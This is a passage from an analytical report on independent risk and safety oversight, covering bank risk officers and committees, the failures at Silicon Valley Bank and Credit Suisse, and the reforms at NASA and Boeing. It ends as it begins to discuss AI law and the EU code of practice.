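- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's, with stock and options left out of the CRO's pay
- whether any independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking or finance
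- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

The index combines the six items using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. This meant the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves. In the index, rank and pay indicate a CRO's power, and two other items indicate how seriously the directors take risk. The index does not include whom the CRO reports to.

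Their main measure was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent across the sample. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4 percent lower when banks were compared with each other, and 13.2 percent lower when each bank was compared with itself in other years. That would reduce the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7 percent to about 4.4 or 4.1 percent, which is useful but modest.

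Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis. They had lower tail risk, higher profits and a smaller proportion of bad loans (those at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest). Wells Fargo had the highest score of the 72, and Corus Bankshares, whose bank failed in 2009, had the lowest. But Wachovia scored above average and still came close to collapse before Wells Fargo bought it.

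The evidence is less clear on how a strong risk function helped. Powerful CROs may have kept their banks out of risky mortgage securities. High-scoring banks did seem to hold less of these, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

They also split the index in two to see which half mattered. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a well-paid CRO. Over the longer period, neither half had a significant effect on tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. A company that copied only one half, for example by promoting its CRO, could not be confident of getting the benefit.

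The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40 percent in 1994 to 100 percent by 2008, so having one could no longer distinguish the safe banks from the others.

### Careful banks and strong risk officers

A cautious board might refuse to buy risky mortgages and also give its CRO a high rank, in which case the board's caution, rather than the CRO, would have made the bank safe. Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may first hire a strong CRO to control that risk, which would make strong CROs look less useful than they are.

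Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Banks with thinner capital cushions and larger derivatives businesses had higher scores, as one would expect if they hired strong CROs because they needed them. But banks' responses to the 1998 Russian financial crisis suggest that many have a fixed attitude to risk. Banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Earlier research cited in their paper found that the banks that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

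Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for a fixed attitude to risk, but not for a change in that attitude. A new chief executive might sell risky loans and promote the CRO in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. Those other banks' decisions should not directly affect the bank's losses years later. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk.

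This makes it less likely that changes in attitude explain everything. But it holds only if banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk, which is a strong assumption even after the adjustments for size. Ellul and Yerramilli think both that strong risk functions restrain banks and that cautious banks choose strong risk functions, and they acknowledge that the two effects are very hard to separate.

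### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether the returns on banks' shares from July 2007 to December 2008 were related to whom the chief risk officer reported to. Shares in the 85 larger banks with complete data lost 26 percent on average.

After adjustments for size, capital and other differences, banks whose CRO reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest of the sample, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest this is because a chief executive wants growth and may neglect warnings that would slow it.

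The gap of about 52 points comes from very few banks. Of the 85, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of seven, one bank that does 70 points better than the others raises the group's average by 10 points. The direction of the result may be right, but its size is not a good guide to what another company would gain. Aebi and colleagues also could not rule out that careful banks had chosen the board reporting line.

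A CRO's executive rank did not seem to help. All six CROs who reported to the chief executive sat on their bank's executive board, the top management group, and their banks did worst. In the larger sample of 372 banks, whether the CRO sat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. These results fit poorly with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which counts executive rank as a strength, although they combined rank with other factors and measured tail risk as well as returns.

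Having a board risk committee did not help by itself either. The estimates imply that a bank whose committee never met would have done about 31 points worse than a bank with no committee, and that each additional meeting a year was associated with a result about 5 points better. A committee therefore had to meet at least seven times a year for the bank to do better than one without a committee, and the average was about four. Directors who were already worried may have met more often, so holding more meetings would not necessarily produce the same gain.

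### Risk officers who increased risk

The strongest contrary evidence is a sociology paper, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), which found that banks that appointed CROs went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that contributed to the crisis. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower defaults. A bank can use one to protect itself against a loss or to make a large bet with little money.

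Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two mechanisms, one of which concerns CROs' goals. Many banks created the post after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, when Congress and regulators wanted tighter control. But the people who filled it had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. By that standard, a bank that stays far below its permitted level of risk is wasting an opportunity. According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, CROs advertised their ability to comply with the law while taking their banks to the edge of the "risk cliff". Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk up to the allowable limit.

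The other mechanism is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. After a bank appointed a CRO, its trading desk managers policed their own behaviour less. Sah and Stiglitz predicted a similar effect with two judges, each of whom takes less care because the other will also check.

The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, went too far when it compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. The CROs were not trying to cause losses. They relied on models that wrongly showed the risks to be within limits. Some of the causation may also have run the other way, with banks hiring a CRO because they intended to trade more derivatives.

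The finding conflicts less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than it seems to, for three reasons. First, Ellul and Yerramilli studied how much power a CRO had, whereas Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied what happened after a bank appointed one, and a bank can appoint a CRO without giving them much power. Second, the studies measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives and still lose less in a crisis if it manages them well. Third, Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a bank's score before the crisis and the volume of derivatives it traded during it, so their results give no reason to think that strong CROs kept banks from using derivatives.

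Researchers disagree about whether financial expertise on the board helps. A bank scores higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index if a member of its risk committee has experience in finance. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more former bankers and insurers on the whole board tended to have lower returns in the crisis, though the effect was often not significant. They also cite research in which boards with more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did better until it came. People who understand a risk well may be more willing to take it. An independent reporting line protects a CRO who wants to object, but it doesn't help if the CRO agrees with the traders about what the bank should maximise.

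### What happened when the law required it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something close to an experiment by requiring risk committees and CROs at banks that had not chosen to have them. Listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO. If these arrangements alone make banks safer, risk should have fallen at the banks that had to adopt them.

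Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues found no evidence that either a risk committee or a chief risk officer (CRO) affected bank risk. Their paper, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold for a risk committee with banks just below it. It also compared changes in risk at banks that had to adopt the new arrangements with changes at banks that already had them.

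*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed. A researcher who looked only at banks with new committees, before and after, would have credited the committees with a decline that something else caused.

The result is firmer for committees than for CROs. In a post about the study, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) explained that too few banks had assets near the $50 billion CRO threshold to compare those just above and below it. Their evidence on CROs therefore rests on comparing changes over time. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none, particularly for rare disasters.

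*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes banks that voluntarily set up a risk committee before 2010 from those that did so later because of the law. Banks that set one up because of the law did not become less risky. Those that had done so voluntarily had lower tail risk afterwards, although their share prices were more volatile overall. If the voluntary committee had more risk expertise, the bank had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk it took.

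This pattern suggests that much of the apparent benefit of good structure comes from the kind of bank that chooses it. But a committee may also work better when the directors wanted it and use it, because a bank that sets one up only to satisfy a regulator can hold the required meetings without changing anything else.

Risk committees also did not clearly help during the crisis itself. Stulz and colleagues found that, among banks with more than $10 billion in assets, those with a risk committee in 2006 had no lower risk in 2007 and 2008 than those without one, and that the committee's expertise made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that board oversight reduced tail risk in those years. However, Stulz and colleagues had only 77 observations and did not measure how often the committees met.

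They also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees in 2017. The chairs dealt directly with their chief risk officers, often by phone between meetings, and several thought a good relationship helped them hear bad news sooner. Few reported much disagreement with management over risk policy. Committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, which left less time to look for dangers that regulators had not thought of.

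### The dual reporting rule

The Federal Reserve issued detailed rules implementing the law in 2014. The CRO of a large bank holding company must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An independent director must chair the committee, which must meet at least quarterly. The CRO oversees company-wide risk limits, monitors compliance with them, and reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a mandatory risk committee to $50 billion in assets.

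This arrangement is meant to give the CRO a part in decisions and a way to bypass a chief executive who won't listen. In the three lines model, the CRO belongs to the second line but has direct access to the board.

The rule does not expressly give the CRO authority to stop an activity. If traders exceed a limit, the CRO can report it, but whether anyone has to stop depends on the bank's own policies. The studies of the Dodd-Frank Act do not isolate the effect of the dual reporting line, so its value has to be judged partly from cases.

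### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits tripled in the boom of 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Customers could withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, and rates rose sharply in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

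The bank was large enough to need a CRO under the federal rule, but the post was vacant from April 2022 until around the end of the year. The danger was growing fastest during those months, and although the second reporting line formally existed, there was no permanent CRO to use it.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision gives reasons to doubt that a CRO would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had exceeded its internal limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, so the problem had persisted for years while it had a CRO. It also bought most of the bonds before the post became vacant.

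The review also describes how, in April 2022, when its model showed too much risk, the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. Assuming that deposits would stay longer made them a better match for the bank's long-term bonds, so the measured risk fell, although the bank had sold nothing and its customers were as free to leave as before. A limit works only if the people it restrains cannot choose how to measure compliance. A strong CRO would have insisted on independent evidence for the new assumption.

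The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's 2023 proxy statement. That was unusually active by Aebi and colleagues' measure. But the Federal Reserve found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held managers accountable for controlling them. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

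Government supervisors, who were independent of the bank, were also slow to force changes. By May 2022 they had identified serious weaknesses in the board's oversight and in risk management. The CRO post was probably left empty because the bank's leaders did not treat risk as urgent. Filling it promptly would have helped only if they had also let the new CRO sell bonds or buy protection against rising rates, and either step would have reduced the earnings on which their pay depended.

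### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had plenty of risk staff, and they saw the danger that cost it about $5.5 billion in March 2021. Its client Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, used contracts called swaps to make huge bets on a few companies' shares. Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse when they fell. The bank covered its side of the bet by buying the shares, so it would lose money only if they fell and Archegos could not pay.

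The client's deposit, called margin, was supposed to protect the bank in that case. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to reduce the margin on Archegos's swaps to a flat 7.5 percent. With a 7.5 percent deposit, if a client defaults and the shares fall 20 percent before the bank can sell them, the bank loses 12.5 percent of the position.

The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report in July 2021. The report found that the bank's systems had given a warning. By the summer of 2020, the estimated exposure to Archegos was more than ten times the bank's limit for that client. Risk staff raised this with the business, which promised to get more margin but then did not pursue it.

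A committee of senior business and risk staff at Credit Suisse discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no firm deadline for reducing the bank's exposure. The committee discussed Archegos again on 8 March 2021. By then the bank had proposed new terms with higher margin, but Archegos kept putting off discussing them. While waiting for an answer that month, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion owed under the existing terms. Archegos defaulted less than three weeks after the committee's second discussion.

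Credit Suisse's contracts allowed it to demand more margin at short notice without Archegos's agreement. Staff were afraid of losing the client, though the bank had earned less than $20 million from it in 2020. The head of the risk team inside the business had previously worked in sales and managed the bank's relationship with Archegos. This is an extreme example of a disadvantage of placing risk staff inside the business, since the person best placed to press the client had spent years trying to keep it happy.

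But the separate risk department failed too. Its staff did not work for the traders and could have taken a breach of that size to the top of the bank, yet Paul, Weiss found that the matter did not reach the group's chief executive or its CRO until the week of the default. Credit Suisse was Swiss, so the American rule did not govern its group CRO. A dual reporting line at the top would have made little difference anyway, because nobody had told the CRO about the client and the CRO therefore could not have told the board.

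The investigators found no fraud, and blamed people in both the business and risk departments who had failed to act on what they knew. Credit Suisse's staff could let a client exceed its limit for months while they discussed it. If the bank's systems had blocked new trades for any client far over its limit until the CRO personally approved an exception, the risk staff would not have had to persuade the business. The CRO would also have heard about Archegos in the summer of 2020, when the bank still had more than six months to reduce the exposure.

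## NASA and Boeing: independent engineering authority after fatal accidents

Credit Suisse's risk staff knew that a client was far over its limit, but they had to persuade the business to act. NASA engineers were in a similar position in January 2003. They suspected that insulating foam had damaged the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and they wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. The managers running the flight decided against requesting them. On 1 February the damaged wing failed as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

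The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructed the space shuttle's last flight from e-mails, logs and recordings of meetings. It concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. NASA then tried to take authority over technical standards away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Boeing made a similar attempt in 2019, after two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed.

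### Three requests for photographs

NASA's photo analysts noticed the foam strike the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and none of their cameras clearly showed where it had struck. Their chair asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, whether the military could photograph the wing. Hale agreed to look into it and called the military five days later.

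Meanwhile, a group of NASA and contractor engineers called the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage using a model named Crater. It predicted a hole deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage, but its developers had checked it only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. The engineers all agreed that they needed pictures.

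On 21 January the team made its request in two ways. A contractor's manager telephoned the head of shuttle systems integration, and Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, e-mailed a manager in his own engineering division. Rocha avoided the flight's chain of command largely because the mission's managers had taken so little part in the team's work. As a result, those managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

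Hale's call the next morning prompted the military to start looking for suitable cameras. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, heard about it and asked four other managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images, and none did. Ham did not ask the engineers analysing the strike, and later said publicly that she had not known they wanted pictures. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

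The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request. A contractor's manager had told one of them that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need", and they could not prove that need without the images. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding colleagues of the posters with instructions to speak up about safety. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

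Ham had reasons to hope that the foam was harmless. She was due to help manage the next launch, about a month away, and NASA's rules would have required a delay if foam was a serious danger. That delay could have held up a space station part that NASA was determined to launch by 19 February 2004. Headquarters had given employees a screensaver that counted down to that date. During the flight, Ham wrote that the earlier argument for flying despite foam loss "was lousy then and still is", but she was mostly concerned with what this meant for later launches.

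Some managers also believed that nobody could repair serious damage in orbit, so pictures would make no difference. The investigators found that these managers had not studied the question. Rocha's request had listed some options, such as changing the shuttle's path or its temperature before re-entry.

On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the debris team's results that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed how uncertain its analysis was but concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, a manager summarised the results for Ham's team, and nobody asked a technical question. Mission Control had already written to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

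The Columbia engineers needed the right to collect evidence without first proving that something was wrong. The right to stop work would not have helped, because the shuttle was already in orbit. An organisation also gives up much less by granting a right to collect evidence than by granting a veto. In this case, using it would have interrupted some science experiments while the shuttle turned its wing towards the cameras.

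### Safety staff who depended on the programme

A warning did reach NASA's highest-ranking safety official, Bryan O'Connor. Mike Card, who worked in O'Connor's headquarters safety office, discussed the images with him on 22 January, and O'Connor said he would defer to shuttle management. A week later, Card and the head of space flight discussed a military offer of help. The head of space flight accepted it on condition that the photography did not interfere with the mission, but nobody took any pictures.

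O'Connor did not work for the shuttle programme, so he had a separate channel to senior leadership, which the engineers lacked. But he had little independent information with which to challenge the programme's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation could not do its own detailed analyses. Its staff could either approve what the engineers and managers had decided or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more.

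The way NASA funded shuttle safety was a large part of the problem. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's regional centres, and its budget determined how much it could buy, so the people checking the programme depended on it for their jobs. The programme's manager had only one person on safety staff.

At Johnson Space Center, one official held four safety roles spanning the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also ran a safety review before each launch on behalf of headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. He was responsible for several checks that might have looked independent on an organisation chart.

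The programme also decided when to waive its own technical rules. NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them so flights could continue without a redesign. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A programme manager who wanted to launch on time could hardly judge neutrally whether an old waiver still made sense.

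Safety staff were largely silent in the meetings about the foam, although NASA had told the investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble. More independence would have made it easier for them to speak up, but a separate safety team that relied on the Crater model could have reached the same reassuring answer. It would have needed its own analysts or the power to order the photographs.

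### The warning from 1986

NASA had already had a chance to fix its safety program after the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. A seal in one of the booster rockets had failed, and seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had noticed that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony.

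The evening before the launch, NASA managers held a teleconference about the seals with Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's safety and reliability, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

Seal problems had been increasing for two years. On the shuttle's first nine flights, staff found one problem with the type of seal that later failed. They found such problems on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. The head of quality at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once somebody assembles the data, but nobody had done so. Budget cuts had left him short of staff, and he reported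 to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office within months. However, its head could set policy and give advice but did not manage the safety staff at the centres, who were still funded largely by the programmes they checked.

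Government auditors criticised this funding in 1990 and recommended that NASA centralise it, but NASA did not. A review team warned in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and a task force repeated the point in 2002. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

The new office's record is strong evidence that a reporting line to the top is not enough. NASA followed the most visible part of the recommendation but left budgets and authority much as they were. Seventeen years later, its safety staff were silent again. Banks that appointed a risk officer because the law required it also showed no clear fall in risk. But this does not prove that central funding would have prevented the loss of Columbia, since NASA was also cutting staff and handing work to contractors during those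 years.

### What the Columbia investigators wanted

The investigators proposed an independent technical engineering authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, check that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators also proposed giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of all the shuttle programme's safety staff.

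An independent engineering authority goes further than giving a safety chief access to the board, because a programme manager who wanted an exception would have to ask engineers who gained nothing from an on-time launch. The power to decide what counted as an anomaly also mattered. After a flight in October 2002, the programme had classified a foam strike as less serious than every earlier loss of foam from the same place, and had set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next launch.

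The proposal drew on the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, in which the engineers who control the technical requirements have their own budget and are responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate team of inspectors. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, which makes it harder to replace someone for being inconvenient. This keeps safety close to the engineering, which OpenAI also hoped to do by placing its safety teams inside research, but the Navy's engineers are not responsible for meeting the schedule.

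The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This record cannot be credited to the structure alone, because the Navy also trained its staff relentlessly. It had held a seminar on the Challenger accident 143 times, and NASA managers had attended one of these sessions shortly before the inquiry.

The investigators also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force from the design stage onwards. They reported that 2.9 percent of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. This suggests that thorough outside checking helps. But the two groups could have differed in many other ways, including the rockets they used and how much the customer was willing to pay, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to the checks.

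In their report, the investigators predicted that NASA's staff would resist the changes (Columbia Accident Investigation Board).

### How NASA built and revised the authority

NASA began by creating an engineering and safety centre that could carry out technical reviews outside the programmes' chain of command. It planned to fund the centre through the safety office and use it to give all employees another way to raise concerns. An engineer in Rocha's position could have taken his doubts there without having to persuade his manager.

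The technical authority took longer. At first, headquarters issued "warrants" to individual engineers, who made the final decisions on standards in their fields. NASA also had outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had set up after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Eleven of the panel's members and consultants resigned in September 2003, SpaceNews reported. Congress then required a new panel to report every year on whether NASA was following the Columbia recommendations. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, also asked the new panel for advice on technical authority, according to the panel.

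NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had been worried about the agency's independent technical authority since 2004, but its chairman, retired admiral Joseph Dyer, was later pleased with NASA's progress, according to Aviation Week's *ASAP chair sees NASA ITA progress*.

Under Griffin, NASA replaced the warrants with a broader system. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes three authorities, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the power starts with the administrator, who delegates it to the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer, and they delegate it to people at the centres. Everyone who holds it must be funded from outside the programme they check. If they disagree with a programme manager, the dispute goes up one level at a time, to the administrator if necessary, until somebody resolves it.

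The revised system kept the independent funding that NASA had for more than a decade refused to introduce. It also put the authority near the hardware, among people who could notice a problem early. But it is less independent than the investigators had proposed, because the final decision belongs to the administrator, who answers to the president and Congress for NASA's costs and schedule as well as its safety.

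A clear test of this came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, still O'Connor, both recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had dealt with more of the foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely in July.

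In 2003 O'Connor deferred to the programme in private, but in 2006 he formally objected and the administrator, Griffin, had to take responsibility for going ahead. The reform had made an important difference, although the technical authority could not stop a launch on its own. One successful flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since even a risky launch usually succeeds.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of another 22 flights without a loss was about two in three ((111/113)²² ≈ 0.68). NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit, as Rocha's team had wanted, and these changes may also explain the record.

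Some of the people who reviewed NASA's return to flight praised the staff's work on individual recommendations but criticized the agency's leaders. In observations published by SpaceRef, they wrote that the leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again, and so had missed opportunities to deal with the "dysfunctional organizational behavior" that both accident inquiries had described.

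### Starliner

That criticism came up again two decades later with Boeing's Starliner. The spacecraft took its first crew to the International Space Station on 5 June 2024 and had propulsion problems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that NASA extended the mission from a planned 8 to 14 days to 93 days. NASA brought the spacecraft back empty, and its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

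NASA released an investigation of the flight in February 2026. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged Starliner's technical faults but said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, which "could create a culture incompatible with human spaceflight", Scientific American reported. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that Isaacman also called it a mistake not to have declared the flight a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, from the beginning.

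A Type A mishap normally leads to a formal independent investigation. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* says NASA set up the investigating team only in 2025, months after the spacecraft landed. NASA's shuttle managers had likewise classed foam strikes as a maintenance problem. As with General Motors' stalling cars, the label affected how closely others examined the problem.

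NASA's technical authority had existed for about 20 years by then, and it did not prevent the poor decisions that Isaacman described. It may still have helped when NASA chose not to put the crew back in a spacecraft it did not trust, despite the embarrassment to both the agency and Boeing. In 2003, by contrast, the shuttle's managers had not even wanted to find out how bad the damage was.

### Boeing's reorganisation after the 737 MAX crashes

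Boeing's reform followed two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In both, software on a 737 MAX responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Before the reform, many of Boeing's engineers answered mainly to the business managers of the aircraft they worked on, who were also responsible for cost and delivery dates.

In 2019 Boeing moved its engineers under the company's chief engineer. It also set up a central safety organisation, whose head reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. These changes gave engineers some formal independence from the aircraft programmes, but the chief executive would still settle any serious dispute between the chief engineer and the commercial aircraft business.

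Congress ordered an outside review in 2020, and a panel of experts from industry, government, labour and academia published its findings in February 2024. The panel had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, according to The Air Current. The publication saw the findings as evidence of deep fractures in the company's attempts to build a safety culture through numerous reorganisations.

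Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Employees who checked Boeing's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing also kept changing its safety training and procedures, which confused staff. A company that answers each problem with a new procedure can add to this confusion, because people have to keep relearning whom to tell and how.

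The fear of retaliation arose because some Boeing employees check their own company's aircraft against the safety rules on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They are supposed to judge the aircraft as the regulator would, and Boeing had reorganised the group's management to protect them from interference. pslhub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reports the panel's conclusion that the new arrangement, "while better", still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking of employees for furlough.

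This finding is more useful than the general complaint about culture because it identifies which part of independence was missing. An employee with a new boss and the legal power to withhold approval may still hesitate to use that power if an unhappy manager can influence who is laid off in the next downturn. Boeing could fix this by giving layoff decisions to somebody with no stake in the aircraft's delivery.

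The panel's work does not show that the 2019 reorganisation failed completely. Nobody made the same measurements before the crashes, so employees might have been even more afraid in 2018. Surveys also tend to find some gap between managers and staff at any large company. But the gap remained more than four years after Boeing announced the changes.

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

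### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The aircraft was only a few months old.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that four bolts meant to hold this "door plug" in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets. Boeing's rules required them to record the opening, which would have led to an inspection when they closed the plug. They did not record it, so the inspection never happened.

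The safety board concluded in June 2025 that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the process for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA for ineffective oversight of Boeing.

The 2019 reorganisation focused mostly on design engineers, because the crashes had involved a design fault. Having those engineers report to the chief engineer did little to prevent a factory mechanic from opening a part without recording it. The board's safety committee could not have spotted one missing record, but it could have asked how often Boeing's workers failed to record removed parts and whether the new safety organisation was checking.

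A physical or software barrier might have been more reliable than another reporting line. For example, Boeing could have stopped an aircraft from moving to the next production stage until somebody had inspected and photographed its door plugs. That would have worked even if the mechanic had forgotten the paperwork and nobody had raised an alarm.

### How independent each reform was

| Feature | NASA's revised technical authority | Boeing after 2019 |
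|---|---|---|
| Budget | Separate from the programmes it checks | Set within the company |
| Appointment and pay | Authority comes from the administrator, not the programme | New managers for engineers, but pay and furlough ranking still allowed retaliation against staff acting for the FAA |
| Stop authority | Can refuse exceptions, but the administrator can overrule it | Staff acting for the FAA can withhold approval of a design or aircraft |
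| Largely untouched | Pressure on the administrator, and habits of decision-making | Factory work, and fear of speaking up |

NASA changed more than Boeing did. Its most important step, which it had failed to take after Challenger, was to fund safety engineers separately from the programmes they oversee. A safety engineer whose salary does not come from the programme is freer to challenge its manager, and one with a separate budget can order a test that the programme does not want. Boeing changed who its engineers reported to, but their funding still came from a company that needed to deliver aircraft.

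Boeing's arrangement provided stronger stop authority than NASA's, because the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA got their power from a regulator. Boeing's chief executive could not simply overrule them the way Griffin overruled his technical authorities at NASA. But such authority is of little use if the person holding it is afraid to use it, and Boeing still influenced these employees' pay and job security.

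Neither reform gave the independent staff complete control over what they could learn. NASA's engineers in 2003 could not get a photograph, and Boeing's inspectors in 2023 did not know that anyone had opened the door plug. People who judge whether work is safe need to be able to order tests and see records without asking those in charge of the schedule, and they need to be told automatically when someone departs from the normal process.

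## What AI law and published proposals require

The new AI laws require companies to decide who is responsible for safety and to report serious incidents. But they mostly let companies choose whom a safety team reports to, and they don't give that team a right to stop work. An AI developer could therefore respond much as NASA did after the Challenger accident. NASA created the safety office that investigators had asked for, but its programmes still largely funded the safety staff who checked them.

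### Four responsibilities in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), as this code is called, divides the management of these risks into four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each.

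| Responsibility | Main task | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
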